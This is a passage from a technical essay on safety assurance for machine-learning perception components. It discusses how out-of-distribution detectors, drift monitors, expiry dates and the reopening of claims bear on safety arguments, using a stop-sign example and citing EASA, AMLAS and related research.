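Kläs and colleagues' objection to putting a number on advanced out-of-scope detectors applies specifically to estimating e. Developers can measure such a detector's false alarm rate on in-scope inputs and compare the detector with others on chosen collections of unfamiliar images. But estimating e would require a sample in which every kind of out-of-scope input appears as often as it will in use, and nobody has such a sample.

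The benchmark results described earlier show how much the bound depends on the sample the developers choose. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score missed 9% of house numbers and 84% of scenes, so e would be 0.91 or 0.16. With q at 0.01 and no failures in scope, the bound is 0.0009 in the first case and 0.0084 in the second. The first comfortably meets the target, while the second is four times too high.

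The GPS figure avoids this problem because it concerns a kind of input that the developers can describe. In effect, Kläs and colleagues calculate e as a weighted sum over known causes and give the rest no credit:

e = 0.5 · 0.99 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.495.

A developer could claim credit for a learned detector in the same way. If mud on the lens accounted for 10% of out-of-scope inputs, and labelled tests showed that the detector caught at least 95% of such images, e would rise to 0.59. The 10% would still be an estimate from fleet records and expert opinion, since the tests would not measure it. A developer who overestimates the share of known causes also overestimates e, so the estimated share of unknown causes should err on the high side.

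### Arguments for giving detectors more credit

Some safety researchers and regulators rely on detectors more readily. Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, include a novelty detector in a safety argument and report a large reduction in risk. They used reinforcement learning to train several agents to reach a goal on a ten-by-ten grid without hitting obstacles, then added an obstacle of a kind the agents had never encountered. The detector treated a situation as uncertain when the agents proposed different moves.

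Agents also disagree when two routes are equally good, which is harmless. An improved detector therefore repeated the calculation with a familiar obstacle in place of the new one and used only the difference between the two results. The average probability of a hazard from the new obstacle was 4.2% without a detector, 0.39% with the simple detector, and 0.25% with the improved one. Both detectors had a false alarm rate of about 11%. If the safety claim required a hazard probability below 0.3%, only the improved detector would satisfy it.

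These figures correspond to detecting about 94% of the hazards, well above the 80% in the earlier calculation. But the researchers chose and placed the new obstacle themselves, and the improved detector has to know which object to replace with a familiar one. They also assumed that an agent always avoids the obstacle after an alarm. The result is a detection rate for one kind of change in a very simple world. It would support a claim about new obstacles on that grid, which is more than most novelty detectors can support. Eilers and colleagues say certification would need further work on more realistic applications.

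In a concept paper giving guidance to developers, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says that machine-learning systems that assist pilots or work alongside them should be able to monitor whether their inputs are within the boundaries in which their performance is guaranteed. This monitoring should cover the distribution of the inputs as well as their range. A range check could detect a landing approach that is too steep, but a distribution check would also have to detect that an airline now lands mostly in haze, even if each landing is within the limits.

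EASA treats input monitoring as one source of evidence among several, although this wording could suggest that performance is assured as long as the inputs stay within the boundaries. The concept paper also expects separate monitoring of the system's outputs and of its confidence in them. It expects developers to record data in service and use them for a continuing safety assessment, for example of input drift. EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes a first proposal with general requirements and a second, planned for 2026, to apply them to individual areas of aviation.

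*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that input monitoring can ensure that operating conditions match those during learning. It adds in the same paragraph that such detectors are still a research topic and that their reliability "is not guaranteed". An assurance argument that cites the first statement should also cite the second, because it is the main reason to doubt the first.

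### The detector's own error rates can change

The detection rates d and e and the false alarm rate all come from tests, so they depend on the stationarity assumption as much as the component's failure rate does. In the stop-sign example, the value of 0.30 for d is based on the missed signs that the failure detector caught in the test set. Suppose most missed signs in winter are covered with snow, and the component is confidently wrong about them. If d falls to 0.10 while f stays at its limit of 0.0025, the probability of an undetected failure rises to 0.0025, a quarter above the target.

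The argument is circular if its only evidence that conditions are stable is a detector whose error rates hold only in stable conditions. Engineers can partly avoid this circularity by testing the detector during its service life. For example, they could regularly feed the detector images with a simulated lens fault, without passing those images to the controls. If 29 such images in a row raise an alarm, the engineers can be 95% confident that the detection rate for that fault is at least 90%, provided the tests are independent. Such tests work only for changes that engineers can describe and reproduce.

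A detector may also raise no alarm because it has stopped working. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a safety framework for robots, lists outdated information, wrong thresholds, interrupted services and too many alerts among the ways monitors fail. A lack of false alarms can help reveal that a detector has stopped working. If a working window test has a false alarm rate of 5%, it has only a 0.6% chance of raising no alarm in 100 independent batches. An engineer who sees no alarms over that many batches should check that the test is running before using the record as evidence of safety.

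### A narrower claim

The claim that "conditions are unchanged" covers every possible shift, including those a detector cannot register. Developers can defend a narrower claim, that the monitoring system detects named changes above a stated size within a stated time and that detection leads to a safe response. This claim is about the monitoring system, so they can test it by creating each change and measuring what happens.

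*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives a practical format for such claims. For each monitored condition, developers should specify the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the rule for deciding that the assumption has failed, the response and its deadline, and the person or body that resolves the event. The table shows some possible entries for the stop-sign component.

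| Named change | Monitor | What the argument claims | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car leaves Germany | GPS rule | Detection in at least 99% of cases | The driver takes over |
| More country roads | Window test on detector scores | Detection of a rise from 10% to 30%, nearly always within 200 minutes of driving | Engineers recalculate the failure rate for the new mix |
| More missed signs, for any reason | Audit labels | An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 with about 8,000 labelled stop signs | The operator restricts the function |
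| A new traffic code | A named employee tracks legislation | Review of every amendment before it takes effect | Developers relabel the affected images and test again |

The 200-minute figure comes from the earlier window test, with one independent image per minute. The same entry does not cover a rise from 10% to 12%, which would take far longer to detect. If a rise of that size could break the safety target, the developers need a more sensitive monitor or a larger safety margin.

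The time limit matters because failures continue until the system responds. Suppose a camera fault occurs once in 1,000 hours of driving, and the component fails on every image until the car reacts. If detection and response together take six minutes, faulty images make up 0.01% of the total and add 0.0001 to the failure probability. If they take three hours, they add 0.003, which exceeds the whole target of 0.002. A window test that needs 200 minutes of data is therefore too slow for this fault, though it is adequate for a gradual change in routes.

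The response to an alarm needs evidence too. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* points out that a person who is handed control has very little time to understand the situation, the reason for the handover and the available actions. A test showing that an alarm appears on the dashboard after one second is therefore not enough to establish that the driver will brake in time.

The size of change that matters also differs between situations. Herd and colleagues applied their CUBICS method to a network that detects objects in road images. The network detected 65% of the people in the validation images overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Those 22 were about 0.1% of all the people. If their share rose to 5%, the overall detection rate would fall only from 65% to about 63%, which might never breach a limit on the overall rate. Yet the share of people in the conditions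 where the network is weakest would be fifty times larger. Developers may need a much tighter limit on fog than on ordinary rain, or may have to exclude fog from the operational design domain until they have more data.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a step-by-step guide to safety cases for learned components, has a structure that fits the narrower claim. Developers record the key assumptions behind their tests, monitor them throughout operation, and plan a response in case one fails. In the guide's example, a pedestrian detector is meant only for daylight, so the car measures the light level and hands control to the driver if it gets too dark. AMLAS also mentions statistical checks that inputs stay close to the training data.

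The model argument in AMLAS includes separate claims that the system monitors the erroneous behaviour the developers have identified, that it responds acceptably, and that the component's observed behaviour in use still meets its safety requirements. An absence of alarms may support the first claim, but the third needs evidence about actual performance. AMLAS does not develop that part of the argument in detail and refers readers to other guidance.

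No monitoring test can show that the list of named changes is complete. Developers can account for missing changes in Kläs and colleagues' bound by including them in q and assuming that the detector catches none of them. A long list of tested changes then strengthens the argument without hiding that the list may be incomplete.

### Label shift, concept shift and expiry dates

Label shift can make a system miss its target for failures per hour even when its failure rate per input still holds. In an example from *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a pedestrian detector fails on one in 1,000 obstacles. If it meets one obstacle a minute in a city and one an hour in the countryside, it fails sixty times as often per hour in the city.

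Developers should therefore use information that does not depend on the component to monitor how often it has to make a safety-critical decision. For stop signs, they could use a map to count the signs along each car's route. If they estimate the frequency from the component's own outputs, they also need a random audit to check that its error rates within each class have not changed.

Audits and the tracking of rule changes complement each other in detecting concept shift. A person who follows legislation can act before a new traffic code takes effect, but may not notice that road crews have begun to use an old sign in a new way. An audit can reveal the new use of the sign if the auditors know the correct answer, but only after the component has made mistakes. The auditors also need the current rules, so the person who tracks amendments has to update the auditors' instructions.

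An expiry date limits how long the argument can rely on old evidence when no alarm has been raised. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that the correct answers change in a way that none of the monitors can register. After a year, the chance that this has happened is 11%, with or without an input detector. For shifts that a monthly test catches 70% of the time, with independent misses, the chance that one is present and undetected settles at about 0.5%. A record without alarms is therefore good reason to keep trusting only the parts of the argument that depend on the absence of shifts the monitors can detect.

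The bound of Kläs and colleagues can be used to set an expiry date for the argument. They treat q as growing over time, as signs, buildings and vehicles change. Suppose the developers have shown that f is at most 0.0015, with d at 0.30 and e at 0.495. The bound stays below the target of 0.002 until q reaches about 0.0019. If q starts at 0.0005 and rises by 0.0005 a year, the argument expires after about two years and nine months. The growth rate is again an estimate, so a cautious developer would choose an earlier date.

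Herd and Heinemann suggest a more gradual version, in which a claim's uncertainty increases when no fresh evidence arrives. They also propose using drift monitors to trigger a reassessment before the scheduled date. This is a sensible role for an out-of-distribution detector, because the next labelled test stays on schedule unless an alarm brings it forward.

### Reopening a claim after an alarm

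When the detector raises an alarm, the vehicle has to respond at once, for example by slowing down. The developers then have to find out which parts of the safety case still hold. Hodge and colleagues write that evidence of violated requirements during use would invalidate the safety case. They want developers to prepare an update strategy that covers the immediate action, the assessment of the alarm's impact and the repair.

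In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) describe how an identifier could link each monitor to a particular claim in the assurance argument. When the monitor finds a violation, software marks that claim as "reopened" and attaches the log. A claim can also have a minimum confidence score, such as 0.95, below which it reopens.

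The developers next collect the logs, incident reports and recent changes to the system. They trace which claims depend on the affected evidence and classify each as valid, invalid or uncertain. For each invalid or uncertain claim, they plan a new proof, simulation or manual review, starting with the claims that matter most for safety or take the least effort to repair. Once they have the new evidence, they close the claim, give it a new version number and restore or adjust the monitor's threshold.

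In the stop-sign example, an alarm about country roads would reopen the claim about the overall failure rate, but the claim that the GPS check works could stand because it doesn't depend on the mix of roads. Without links between alarms and claims, engineers would have to review the whole argument or guess which parts were affected.

Abeywickrama and colleagues have implemented only the part that operates before deployment. Their software rebuilds sections of an argument when formal verification results change, and they demonstrate it on a robot that inspects nuclear stores. The reopening procedure is still a design, so there is no evidence yet of how well it handles real alarms. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes another group's related approach, which connects monitoring with certification so that changed conditions can trigger a new safety evaluation.

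Herd and Heinemann's method adjusts confidence gradually. Before deployment, their network found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, and this result set the initial belief in the performance claim. In their simulation, missed cones lowered that belief. The uncertainty still shrank, because bad results are also information, so the developers became more certain of a less favourable figure.

They suggest that larger interventions, such as retraining, should wait until a drop in confidence has lasted for a set period, so that plans do not change after every bad window. This waiting period suits decisions about the argument but should not delay the vehicle's own response.

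False alarms add to the cost of reopening claims. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate would reopen a claim needlessly about 18 times a year. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite earlier work which found that developers maintain safety cases largely by hand, at high cost and with frequent errors. A team working this way will be tempted to raise the detector's threshold until the alarms stop. That raises the miss rate, so the team would have to recalculate every claim that relied on the old rate.

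The team also needs a rule for when it may close a reopened claim. The rule should require labelled results from the new conditions, or a demonstration that the changed inputs do not affect the component's errors. It is not enough for the alarms to stop, because the team can stop them by adding the new images to the detector's reference data. The detector will then treat those images as familiar, although nobody has checked whether the component gets them right. The team should update the reference data only after it has the required evidence, so that the data again consists of conditions in which it has tested the component.
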